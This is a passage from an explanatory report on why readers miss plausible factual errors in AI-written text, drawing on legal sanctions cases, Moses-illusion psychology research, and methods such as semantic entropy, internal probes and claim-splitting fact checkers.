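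One error left in the corrected brief was its citation of *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real 2002 case about using company money for personal benefit. The brief cited it for the idea that people who manage a company on others' behalf nearly always have financial interests that match the company's, but Will found that the idea appears nowhere in the decision.

Removing the quotation marks made the brief harder to check. Anyone could search *Perconti* for the quoted words and find them missing, but once the sentence became a paraphrase, a reader would have to go through the whole decision to be sure that nothing in it supported the claim. Will's letter doesn't describe how the defendants' lawyers found the remaining errors, but they almost certainly had to read the cases.

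Under the court's Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments. Will wrote that lawyers cannot hand this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. She also rejected the complaint about the opponents' manners, because there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer has given a court false citations.

The plaintiffs won the dispute over fees anyway. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Will ordered Richard Rollo, the lawyer who had signed the brief, to pay $2,500. Rollo, who chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. Will did not penalise the firm, because it had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than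 200 employees.

Some newer rules and proposals explicitly cover accuracy as well as whether a case exists. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library. As Brinsa describes it, a bill introduced in New York in November would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly rely on fabricated authority in a ruling, and would count a materially false description of a real decision as fabricated authority.

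## Why readers pass over the error

People can read a false sentence about something they know well without noticing the error. Psychologists have studied this since 1981. Most of their test sentences attach a false claim to a familiar name, much as language models do. Newer studies look at how people judge AI-written text, but they usually group all kinds of errors together.

### The Moses illusion

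When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two". In the Bible, Noah took the animals, and many of those who answer "two" know this.

The psychologists Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the effect in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, then included four like the one about Moses. As Speckmann and Unkelbach recount in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020), participants answered 52.3% of these as if nothing were wrong, despite knowing the relevant facts. The question's implied claim that Moses took the animals is a correct-entity error.

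In a second experiment, participants judged whether statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" were true and missed only 26.5% of the errors. Chatbots mostly write statements, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often readers miss their errors. However, the way participants read the sentences also changed. The first group saw each sentence on a screen for five seconds, while the second read from a booklet, according to the summary of early experiments in Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002).

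Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people to test whether participants notice the error but politely answer the question they think the researcher meant, or whether they just don't care. Every question had a "this can't be answered" option, so that pointing out the error was never rude. In the first two experiments, people still gave the "Moses" answer to about half of the distorted questions. In the other two, some participants gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. On average they fell for 7.8 of 20 distorted questions, compared with 8.9 for people who were paid a flat fee. The money mainly made them choose "don't know" more often, and they identified hardly any more of the distorted questions.

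More time helps readers notice errors more than money does. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025), 100 people answered each question twice. They first had five seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, and they spotted 20.4% of the errors. They then answered with no time limit and spotted 35.9%. They got about 90% of the questions without errors right both times, so ignorance explains little of their failure to spot errors.

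Beucler and colleagues also found that people were less confident when they missed an error than when they correctly answered a question without one, even under time pressure. The error seems to raise some doubt, but usually not enough to change the answer.

### Why a near match is enough

Reder and Kusbit compared four explanations of the illusion in 1991. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, describe how the evidence eliminated three of them:

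- *People notice the error and ignore it to be cooperative.* If so, they should find it easier to report errors than to ignore them. But participants told to answer the gist of each question were faster and more accurate than those told to catch distortions.
- *People skip the wrong word.* If so, they should spend less time on it when they miss the error. When the questions appeared one word at a time, participants if anything spent longer on the wrong word when they missed it.
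- *People fail to retrieve the full fact from memory.* If so, studying the facts just beforehand should help. It made participants quicker and better at answering normal questions, but did not make them better at detecting errors.

The remaining explanation is *partial matching*, in which readers compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it once enough of it fits. Moses fits well enough because he is a biblical leader with a famous story about water. Erickson and Mattson found that the illusion disappeared when the question named Richard Nixon, who does not fit.

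Partial matching is usually useful, because people rarely hear a fact in the same words they learned it in. A reader who required a perfect match would reject most true sentences.

Kamas and colleagues argue that the comparison works on a word's features rather than the whole word. That would make some model errors very hard to see. In the reversed claim about rifampin and apixaban, the wrong word, "inhibitor", shares nearly every feature with the right one, "inducer", except the direction of the effect. None of these experiments tested drug interactions, so applying the argument to this example is an inference.

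#### The closer the substitute, the more people miss

Büttner summarizes several experiments that compared closely and distantly related wrong names. When van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) had Dutch readers judge statements, the readers missed 29% of the errors if the wrong name was closely related to the right one and 16% if it was less closely related. Shafto and MacKay (2000) read questions aloud, and people answered correctly 91% of the time when the wrong name was unrelated to the right one, 67% when it was related in meaning, and 51% when it was similar in both meaning and sound.

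Language models tend to produce close substitutes like Moses rather than distant ones like Nixon, which makes their errors harder for readers to notice. In the FactNet test described earlier, the largest group of wrong answers confused the right entity with a related or similarly named one.

The topic also affects whether people notice an error. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of an accident should be buried, although survivors are alive. When the accident was a plane crash, between 26% and 46% of people noticed the problem, depending on the wording, compared with between 73% and 93% when it was a bicycle crash. People expect deaths in a plane crash, so the question seemed reasonable before they had properly considered the word "survivors".

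### Knowing a fact without using it

Psychologists call this kind of failure *knowledge neglect*. The person knows the fact that would expose the error but does not apply it. To measure it, researchers have to check that people know the fact. Speckmann and Unkelbach did this by following the multiple-choice test with direct questions, such as which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the ark. People got 73% of these right. When the researchers counted only the facts each person had shown they knew, the rate of missed errors fell from 54% to 52%.

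One likely reason is that readers are busy following the argument and working out what to do with the information. Most of what they read is also true, so they seldom stop to test each claim. An experiment by Kamas and colleagues fits this account. Some participants only had to say whether a question was distorted, while others also had to answer it. By Büttner's figures, the first group detected 62% of the distortions and the second 40%. Büttner adds that part of the gap reflects the first group's greater readiness to call any question distorted. Someone who asks a chatbot for a dose or a deadline is like the second group, since they want an answer and are not looking for a mistake.

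Missing an error can also make the correct fact harder to recall later. Beucler and colleagues cite evidence that people who have seen distorted questions do worse when later asked directly for the true fact. A doctor who misses a wrong claim may therefore be slightly less able to recall the right one, although the evidence comes from trivia, not medicine.

### Reading a reversed claim the right way round

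In 1979 the psychologists Peter Wason and Shuli Reich published a sentence that almost everyone misreads: "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." Most people take it to mean that we should never ignore a head injury. But "No missile is too small to be banned," which has the same grammar, means that we should ban all missiles, however small. The first sentence therefore means that we should ignore all head injuries, however trivial. Fewer than 10% of Wason and Reich's participants understood it that way.

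Here readers reverse the meaning of the sentence without realising it. The several negative words may overload them, so they fall back on what makes sense, or they may treat the sentence as a garbled version of something sensible. Paape (2024), in *How do linguistic illusions arise?*, proposes that individual readers do both, sometimes consciously inferring that the writer made a mistake and sometimes reading too superficially to see the problem.

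The second explanation can be written as a calculation. Suppose the text says that a drug "raises" the level of another, and the reader considers whether the writer meant "lowers":

odds of "lowers" after reading = odds of "lowers" before reading × (chance of writing "raises" by mistake / chance of writing "raises" on purpose)

In an invented example, a writer puts down the opposite of the intended word 2% of the time, so the fraction in brackets is 0.02/0.98, or about 0.02. A pharmacist who knows the interaction starts with odds of 100 to 1 that the writer means "lowers". After the pharmacist reads "raises", the odds are still about 2 to 1 for "lowers", so the pharmacist may not notice the error. A patient who knows nothing about the drugs starts with even odds and ends up about 98% sure that the writer meant "raises".

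If readers work in this way, the pharmacist takes the correct meaning from the reversed sentence but may approve the text, and the patient then believes the sentence as written. This would be a particular risk when an expert checks AI text that someone else will use.

The comparison has limits. Wason's sentence is a grammatical puzzle, while most reversed claims from models are simple statements. Such puzzles are more likely in law, where a court may decline to find that a rule does not apply. A model's reversal also differs from a slip of the pen because the model then writes text that fits the wrong word. A pharmacist who silently corrects "raises" to "lowers" will then read advice to halve the dose, which no longer makes sense and might alert them to the error.

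Some of Büttner's test sentences are closer to what models write, such as "Too much salt decreases the risk of heart-disease" and a claim that people go to grocery shops to sell sugar. In this small pilot with 15 participants, people missed about 8% of the altered verbs, roughly the same as for altered names. The facts were extremely familiar, and everyone saw each sentence in three versions, which drew attention to the word that changed. Still, the result suggests that people usually notice when a fact they know very well is reversed. Beucler and colleagues included one reversal among their twenty questions, asking in what year Germany won the Second World War, but their overall rates combine it with substituted names and other words.

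### Easy reading, extra detail and the place of the error

In two experiments, Song and Schwarz (2008, *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*) printed questions like the one about Moses in either a clear font or a hard-to-read one. With the hard-to-read font, people caught more of the errors but answered fewer normal questions correctly. A difficult font therefore seems to make people distrust the first answer that comes to mind, whether or not it is right.

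Readers should notice fewer errors in text that is very easy to read, and models write almost everything smoothly. This link to AI is also an inference, because Song and Schwarz changed how the words looked, and good writing makes a sentence easy to read in a different way. They also measured whether people noticed an error, which is not quite the same as whether they believed a claim.

Detail can hide an error too. Barton and Sanford told people about a plane crash "with many survivors" and asked where the survivors should be buried. With no added detail, or with an irrelevant one such as when the crash happened, 76% of people noticed the problem. With a detail that helped to answer the question, such as that most of the survivors were European, only 49% did. People could use the extra fact to choose an answer, so they thought less about the word "survivors". When the detail pointed to the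 error, by saying that most of the survivors were unhurt, 100% noticed.

AI answers are full of relevant detail. In the reversed claim about rifampin, the correct technical terms help the reader follow the reasoning, which may be why they distract from the one wrong word.

The position of an error in a sentence also affects how often readers notice it. Brédart and Modolo (1988) tested statements in French. When the wrong name was the focus of the sentence, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind", people missed 9% of the errors. When the sentence emphasized something else, as in "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took", they missed 34%. Baker and Wagner (1987) asked people to underline false information in short paragraphs. Participants caught 80% of the false information that appeared in main clauses and 69% of what appeared in subordinate clauses.

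A model might write, "Because rifampin inhibits the enzyme that clears apixaban, the patient should take half the usual dose." The false statement is in the subordinate clause, where it reads as something already agreed, and the reader's attention goes to the dose.

### How people judge answers from AI

The Moses experiments tested people who knew the truth. Many chatbot users ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they can judge the response only by how it sounds.

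Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well this works. They showed American adults questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions were multiple-choice, on subjects from school to professional level, and others were trivia. The researchers also measured the model's own confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, which users don't normally see.

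They summarised each set of judgements with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and type of question | Answers that were right | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
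| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers could barely tell the models' right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well. The models' written explanations did not convey this information. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were right more often than they were.

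In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made readers more confident, but no better at telling right from wrong. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation at all, a difference too small to mean much. When the text itself said "I am not sure", readers did lower their confidence, so they were willing to use a sign of doubt when they got one. (A later section covers warnings and other ways to provide such signs.)

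People also tended to follow the model. On the multiple-choice questions, they answered after seeing the model's answer, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them didn't know enough about the subject to correct the model.

The study did not sort wrong answers by type, and some involved faulty reasoning about physics. Many of the wrong trivia answers were probably real names attached to the wrong question, but this is a guess based on how models usually fail on such questions. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models made more errors than they would in ordinary use. They also told participants not to look up the trivia answers, so the results describe what people can judge from the text alone.

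The models in this test are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes but still sound too sure. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested recent commercial models and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and slightly underconfident on the easiest ones. A model's stated confidence is therefore least reliable on the questions where errors are most common.

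### Do experts catch it?

Expertise helps readers notice these errors, so a doctor or lawyer checking AI text in their own field may miss fewer than these participants, who were students and members of the public. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite a 2017 study by Cantor and Marsh in which expertise reduced the Moses illusion. The large effect of related words also suggests that expertise helps, since "inducer" and "inhibitor" should seem much less alike to a pharmacologist than to a patient.

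The best result for expert review comes from notes that doctors dictate to speech-recognition software. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The conditions were favourable, though, because doctors checking a dictated note know what they said. They may have no memory to compare with a model's claim about a drug. Speech-recognition errors also tend not to fit the sentence, whereas a language model's false claims usually fit very well.

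The same review notes that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. When a claim leaves out a condition, such as the exception to the GDPR's duty to report breaches, the checker has to remember it unprompted.

Language models also draft replies that doctors can send to patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises 23 studies of such drafts. In one, researchers used GPT-4 to answer 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The danger to patients depends on whether doctors send such drafts unedited.

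In trials with real patients, staff seldom used the drafts unedited. Three hospital pilots in the review reported that staff used 12%, about 20%, and between 17.5% and 35.8% of the drafts at all. In the third pilot, staff used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) also found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them.

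This is evidence against the idea that doctors approve whatever the software writes. But the amount of editing is a poor measure of how many errors they catch. A doctor can shorten a reply and change its tone without correcting a wrong dose, just as the lawyers in *Leiske v. Kidd* corrected their brief and left false claims in it. To find out how many errors remain, researchers need to know which drafts contained errors, and a hospital's usage figures don't include that.

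Expertise also can't help an expert who never opens the source, as may have happened with the opposing lawyers in *Noland*.

Checking also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, which compared AI drafts with real replies. It reports that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would need to write a reply themselves. To save time, a doctor can ignore the draft, which would explain the low rates of use, or read it quickly. Reading quickly recreates the conditions under which Beucler's participants missed four errors in five.

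## What repeated answers and the model's internal signals reveal

Some software looks for errors without consulting any source, either by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers, or by reading the numbers inside the model as it writes. Both methods look for signs that the model was guessing, which are an imperfect indication that a claim is false.

### Asking the same question again

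Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A model that never learned which section of the Copyright Act covers fair use may give several section numbers in ten tries. But it may also give the same number in ten different wordings, and a program that compared only the wording would count these as different answers.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by comparing meanings. Their method puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. In its simplest version, the measure is:

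semantic entropy = − Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum covers all the groups. If every answer means the same thing, the entropy is 0. If ten answers have ten different meanings, it is ln 10, or 2.30.

In the invented example below, two models each answer the fair-use question ten times. The right answer is section 107, and the software flags anything with an entropy above 0.5.

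| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Section 106 | 4 times | 10 times |
| Section 107 | 3 times | 0 |
| Section 110 | 2 times | 0 |
| Section 102 | Once | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 1.28 | 0 |
| Flagged? | Yes | No |

Model A's score is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), which is 1.28. Model B's is −(1 × ln 1), which is 0. A third model that correctly answered "section 107" ten times would also score 0, so the software cannot distinguish it from Model B.

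Farquhar and colleagues report a correct-entity error that varies between answers. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered "KRAS G12C" and sometimes answered "KRAS G12D", a different mutation of the same protein. A reader could easily miss the one-letter difference, but repeating the question exposes it.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the method's average AUC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. A version that ignored meaning scored 0.69. The grouping can cause false alarms. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The software treated these compatible answers as a disagreement because the year alone doesn't imply the full date.

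Longer texts must first be split into single claims. For biographies written by GPT-4, the software then wrote questions that each claim would answer and had GPT-4 answer every question three more times. Whether this catches a correct-entity error depends heavily on the question. If a model has wrongly written that rifampin raises the level of apixaban, and the software asks which blood thinner's level rifampin raises, the model may answer "apixaban" every time. Only a question about the direction of the effect could reveal the mistake.

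*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) takes 25 fresh answers to the original prompt instead of writing questions. It sorts the answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, then calculates the entropy of those three groups. The entropy is 0 if all 25 answers support the claim, but also if they all contradict it.

### When the wrong answer keeps coming back

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that all ten answers were identical for about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on one set of questions. That figure doesn't include hallucinations where the model repeated the same error in different words.

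Repeating a question is least useful for catching the errors that a model makes most confidently. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which the model gave at least 95% probability. Among these, agreement between repeated answers had an AUC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B, little better than guessing. The scores are low partly because such confident answers leave little variation to measure, but these are also the answers that a user would most want to check some other way. How thinly the model spread its remaining probability over other tokens was a better guide to errors, with AUCs of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen-8B.

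### Rephrasing the question

Kim and colleagues studied what happens when the wording changes too. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again in up to 30 paraphrases, with several sets of instructions and five settings for randomness. None of the paraphrases added a hint. They then sorted the errors into three groups:

- *Recoverable.* At least one version of the question produced the right answer.
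- *Persistent.* Every version produced a confident wrong answer.
- *Openly uncertain.* No version produced the right answer, but at least one produced an admission of doubt.

Kim and colleagues call recoverable errors "semantic illusions", after the Moses question, and persistent ones "confabulations". Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for errors that change from one try to the next. Claude Opus 4.8's mistake about *Seinfeld* looks recoverable, since clearer wording nearly always produced the right answer.

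About ten paraphrases are enough for this test. Labels based on ten agreed well with labels based on all 30, with a kappa of about 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Adding paraphrases can turn a persistent error into a recoverable one but never the reverse, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper limit.

Even for recoverable errors, the models rarely gave the right answer. On the typical question, Gemma 3 12B gave it for only 17% of paraphrases and Llama 3.1 8B for 13%. A user who asked in ten different ways would see the right answer once or twice, and the most common answer would usually be wrong. The researchers could recognise the right answer because they had an answer key.

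#### What existing detectors miss

Kim and colleagues used these labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, on trivia and other short factual questions. The methods received only the original question. Seven of them use a measure of the model's uncertainty, and the table shows their average results. It also shows the breakdown of errors with and without an invitation to say "I don't know" in one of the instructions.

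| | Persistent | Recoverable | Openly uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by the detectors, no invitation | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed by the detectors, with invitation | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected after detection, no invitation | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Corrected after detection, with invitation | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

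The invitation moved most persistent errors into the openly uncertain group. A single "I don't know" in any version of the question was enough to move an error, so this shift doesn't show that the invitation is an easy remedy. The model asserts the few remaining persistent errors however it is asked, and the detectors missed half of them. That figure varied widely across the seven methods, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so it is a poor guide to how any particular detector performs.

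The detectors were best at finding openly uncertain answers, where they are least needed because readers can already see the uncertainty. A method can therefore score well overall while missing many confident errors.

Kim and colleagues also compared three groups of methods for measuring uncertainty. Methods based on the model's wording, such as an expression of doubt, worked best for openly uncertain answers and worst for persistent errors. Methods that compare several answers corrected more of the recoverable errors than the other two groups. Methods based on signals inside the model were best at detecting persistent errors. This ranking is tentative because each group contained only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to two groups. Both models are also small and well behind current ones.

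Asking the models for a confidence score didn't help identify their wrong answers, because they gave those answers high percentages and gave low ones only when they declined to answer.

### Reading the numbers inside the model

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors and estimates whether the model is making an error. (The features for known and unknown names, covered earlier, are a related kind of internal signal.) Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score each token as the model writes it. The simplest kind uses this formula:

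p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the token's vector near the end of the model, w and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ converts the result to a probability. The score for a name or date is the highest score of any token in it.

To train the probes, the researchers had several models write long, detailed answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and marked the names, dates, numbers and citations in them as supported or not. The training set had about 25,000 answers, including some short ones to trivia questions. For a stronger version, the *LoRA probe*, the researchers also trained small additions to the model itself, which can change how the model writes.

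The table gives detection rates for Llama 3.3 70B when each method wrongly flags 10% of the correct items.

| Type of answer | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, general topics | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long, medical | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| Short, trivia | 55% | 86% | 95% |

The trivia test included only questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or incorrectly all five times, so the probes could identify many questions on which the model reliably failed. But the model may have given five different wrong answers to some of those questions, so the test doesn't isolate errors that repeat exactly.

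The rates for long answers look less impressive in practice. Suppose an answer contains 100 names, dates and numbers, 10 of them wrong. A detector that finds 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct items will flag 7 errors and 9 correct items. It will miss 3 errors, and more than half of the items it flags will be correct.

Obeso and colleagues also let a probe stop the model and replace its answer with "I don't know". On SimpleQA, the share of attempted questions that Llama 3.3 70B got right rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. For every 1,000 questions, the probe cut wrong answers from 549 to 95, but it also cut right answers from 212 to 96.

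The probes were trained on imperfect labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items. The probes still did much better than asking the model whether a sentence from its own long answer contained a hallucination, which gave AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.68.

#### How much the internal signals add

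A probe with a high score may be using information that is also available outside the model. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first combined everything they could learn from outside, including the text, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They then measured, on two small models, how much adding the internal vectors raised the AUC.

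In one task, the models wrote identifiers for cybersecurity weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong only if an identifier didn't exist. Internal vectors raised the AUC by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. In the other task, the models answered multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, and the gains were larger, at 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain shrank to 0.039 when the comparison included more of its written response.

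The first task tested only whether an identifier existed, so a real identifier attached to the wrong weakness would have counted as correct. The internal signals added more in the multiple-choice task, where existence was not the issue and the model had to pick the right answer. Two tasks from one field can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the internal signals are more useful for correct-entity errors than for fabrications.

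### Errors with no false name to flag

Obeso and colleagues use probes to detect wrong entities, which in their study include dates and numbers. They count an entity as wrong if it is incorrect in context, even if it exists, so a wrong year or a real person credited with someone else's book should qualify. But they acknowledge that many factual errors are false relations between real things, in which case "there is no single hallucinated entity to detect".

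The labelling process caught some of these errors by marking a longer phrase, such as one claiming that a named senator's opposition had stopped the US Senate from ratifying something. The senator and the Senate are both real, so any error is in what the phrase says about them. Obeso and colleagues don't report how well the probes did on relations alone. The reversed claim about rifampin and apixaban would be a hard case, because its one false word, "inhibitor", is not a name, date or number.

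The same probes had an AUC of up to 0.88 on mathematics problems, which contain no names to get wrong, so they may have learned a more general sign of error. However, solving an equation is very different from recalling the direction of a drug interaction.

A probe that marked whole phrases would suit false relations better. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained probes to label every token as the start of a hallucinated passage, a continuation of one, or neither. They tested three small models. The probes had difficulty finding the start, scoring 0.11 to 0.35 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall. They scored 0.18 to 0.80 on the rest of the passage. Starts are hard to find because they made up only 0.5% to 2.4% of the tokens. The results also don't separate false relations from other errors.

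Gupta and Buscaldi also found that one model's internal vectors could be used to detect errors in another model's text, sometimes better than the vectors of the model that wrote it. Obeso and colleagues' probes lost little accuracy on other models' text. A company could therefore use an open model to check a closed model's output. These results also mean that a probe doesn't depend on signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the claim. It may work partly by comparing the text with what the reading model has learned, in which case it will miss errors that both models share.

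### Planted negations and swapped terms

In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find an error by reading the text alone. They took 1,001 popular answers from AskScience, a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit, and planted an error in each. They negated a fact in 527 answers and replaced a term in the other 474. For example, they changed "your DNA" to "your RNA" in a sentence about copying errors when cells divide. They recorded the exact position of each error so they could check whether a model pointed to the right place.

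| Model | Found the negated sentence | Found the replaced term |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 7% |

Most of the models located negations more often than replacements, but some of the gap may come from the scoring. For a negation, the model had to mark the sentence, while for a replacement it had to mark the exact term. A model counted as right if its selection and the true error overlapped by at least half, so it would usually fail if it marked the whole sentence containing a wrong term.

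That can't be the whole explanation, because when Gemma and Llama models marked the wrong place for a replaced term, about 91% of their selections didn't overlap with the error at all. They often picked another technical term or a general scientific phrase.

A model must detect an error before it can locate it. GPT-4o correctly judged whether an answer contained an error 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 90% of the altered answers, but its other scores imply that it also flagged over half of the unaltered ones. Wang and colleagues don't report these detection rates separately for negations and replacements, so the difference they found in locating the two kinds of error may not extend to detecting them.

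Negations were much easier to fix than wrong terms. Once a model knew which sentence was negated, turning it back was trivial, since a negation has one obvious alternative. A wrong term could have many alternatives, and GPT-4o restored the original only 28% of the time even when the term was marked.

The rifampin error has features of both kinds. It reverses the claim, but by swapping one technical term for another, with no "not" to draw attention. The models in this test are old, and newer ones should find more errors of both kinds.

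### When to trust these signals

Whether agreement between repeated answers is reassuring depends on how often wrong answers repeat:

odds of an error after agreement = odds before × (chance that a wrong answer repeats / chance that a right answer repeats)

Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong and, when asked again, repeats its right answers 90% of the time. If it repeats its wrong answers 40% of the time, a repeated answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it repeats them 85% of the time, that chance is 19%, barely below the original 20%.

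The cause of an error gives some indication of whether it will recur when the question is repeated. When a model has never learned an arbitrary fact, such as an obscure date of birth, its guesses should vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did for Kalai's birthday. When a more common fact overshadows the right one, or a model applies the rule for a class of drugs to an exception, the same bias affects every answer, so the error is likely to recur. Agreement among repeated answers is therefore better evidence that an answer is correct for a birthday than for an exception to a well-known rule, although no study described here has tested this directly.

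Detecting reversals also requires a lower entropy threshold. If one drug can only raise or lower the level of another, the answers fall into at most two groups, so their entropy can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Software that flags only entropy above 1 would catch Model A's varying section numbers but miss every reversed interaction, even if the model's answers were split five to five.

These signals are most useful for deciding which claims to check first. A medicine dose or a filing deadline needs checking against a source even if the model repeats it ten times and no probe flags it.

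## Checking the claim against its source

Software that carries out a support check usually works in four steps:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Find a source for each claim.
3. Find the passage in the source that deals with it.
4. Judge whether the passage supports the claim.

A correct-entity error can get through at any of these steps.

### Splitting the text

If one of a paragraph's ten statements is false, a single verdict on the whole paragraph isn't much use. FActScore, a method from 2023, made it standard to break a text into short statements and check each one. It scored a biography by the share of its statements that Wikipedia supported.

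A statement extracted from a longer sentence can lose the words that made it true. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) give the example of a sentence saying that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. The program RefChecker extracts the statement that France has a population of 64.5 million, without the date or the exclusion. A source that includes the overseas departments will give a larger number, so a checker may reject a correct sentence.

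Splitting can also hide a false claim. Suppose a model writes that the apixaban label recommends halving the dose for patients who take rifampin. A program could split this into "the label covers patients who take rifampin" and "the label recommends halving the dose for some patients". Both statements are true, because the label recommends half the dose with certain inhibitors, so checking them separately would miss the error of applying that advice to rifampin.

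The *TriQua* method keeps the core statement and attaches details such as the year as separate qualifiers. The checker can mark each part right or wrong, so if the year in the sentence about France is wrong, only one of the three parts is marked wrong. Such details are common enough that *TriQua* attached at least one qualifier to 44% of the facts in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT.

Splitting programs also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues had two AI judges compare the pieces with the 200 long GPT-4 answers they came from. According to the judges, 7% to 9% of RefChecker's pieces did not follow from the original answer, compared with about 2% of *TriQua*'s.

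For short claims, it may be better not to split at all. When the researchers supplied the evidence along with each claim, a large Qwen3.5 model from 2026 scored 86.2 out of 100 on whole claims, 85.9 with *TriQua* and 81.1 with RefChecker. For a smaller model in the same family, whole claims beat *TriQua* by 87.6 to 83.5. One reason is that false alarms add up. *TriQua* rejects a claim if any piece fails. If the checker wrongly rejects a share f of true pieces, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of rejecting a true claim with n pieces is:

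1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 5% and four pieces, that is 19%. This test favoured whole claims, though, because the checker didn't have to search for anything. A short, precise statement may work better as a search query.

*CREDENCE* (2026) describes a case where splitting a sentence into separate claims helped a model check it. Two versions of a sentence about the gene variant APOE4 began with the same two claims about its effects on nerve cells and differed only in whether APOE4 then delays or causes the degeneration of certain cells. When the model checked the whole sentence, it accepted both versions. When it checked the three claims separately, it accepted one version and rejected the other, which matched the answer key. The two shared claims had apparently drawn attention away from the third, as correct details do for human readers.

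#### Two people with one name

Checking facts one at a time misses errors that arise only from how the facts are combined. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked a model for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages on a swimmer of that name, born in 1936, and on an American football figure who died in 1970. The model described a single Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. No such man existed, but the biography scored 100% on FActScore because Wikipedia supports both dates.

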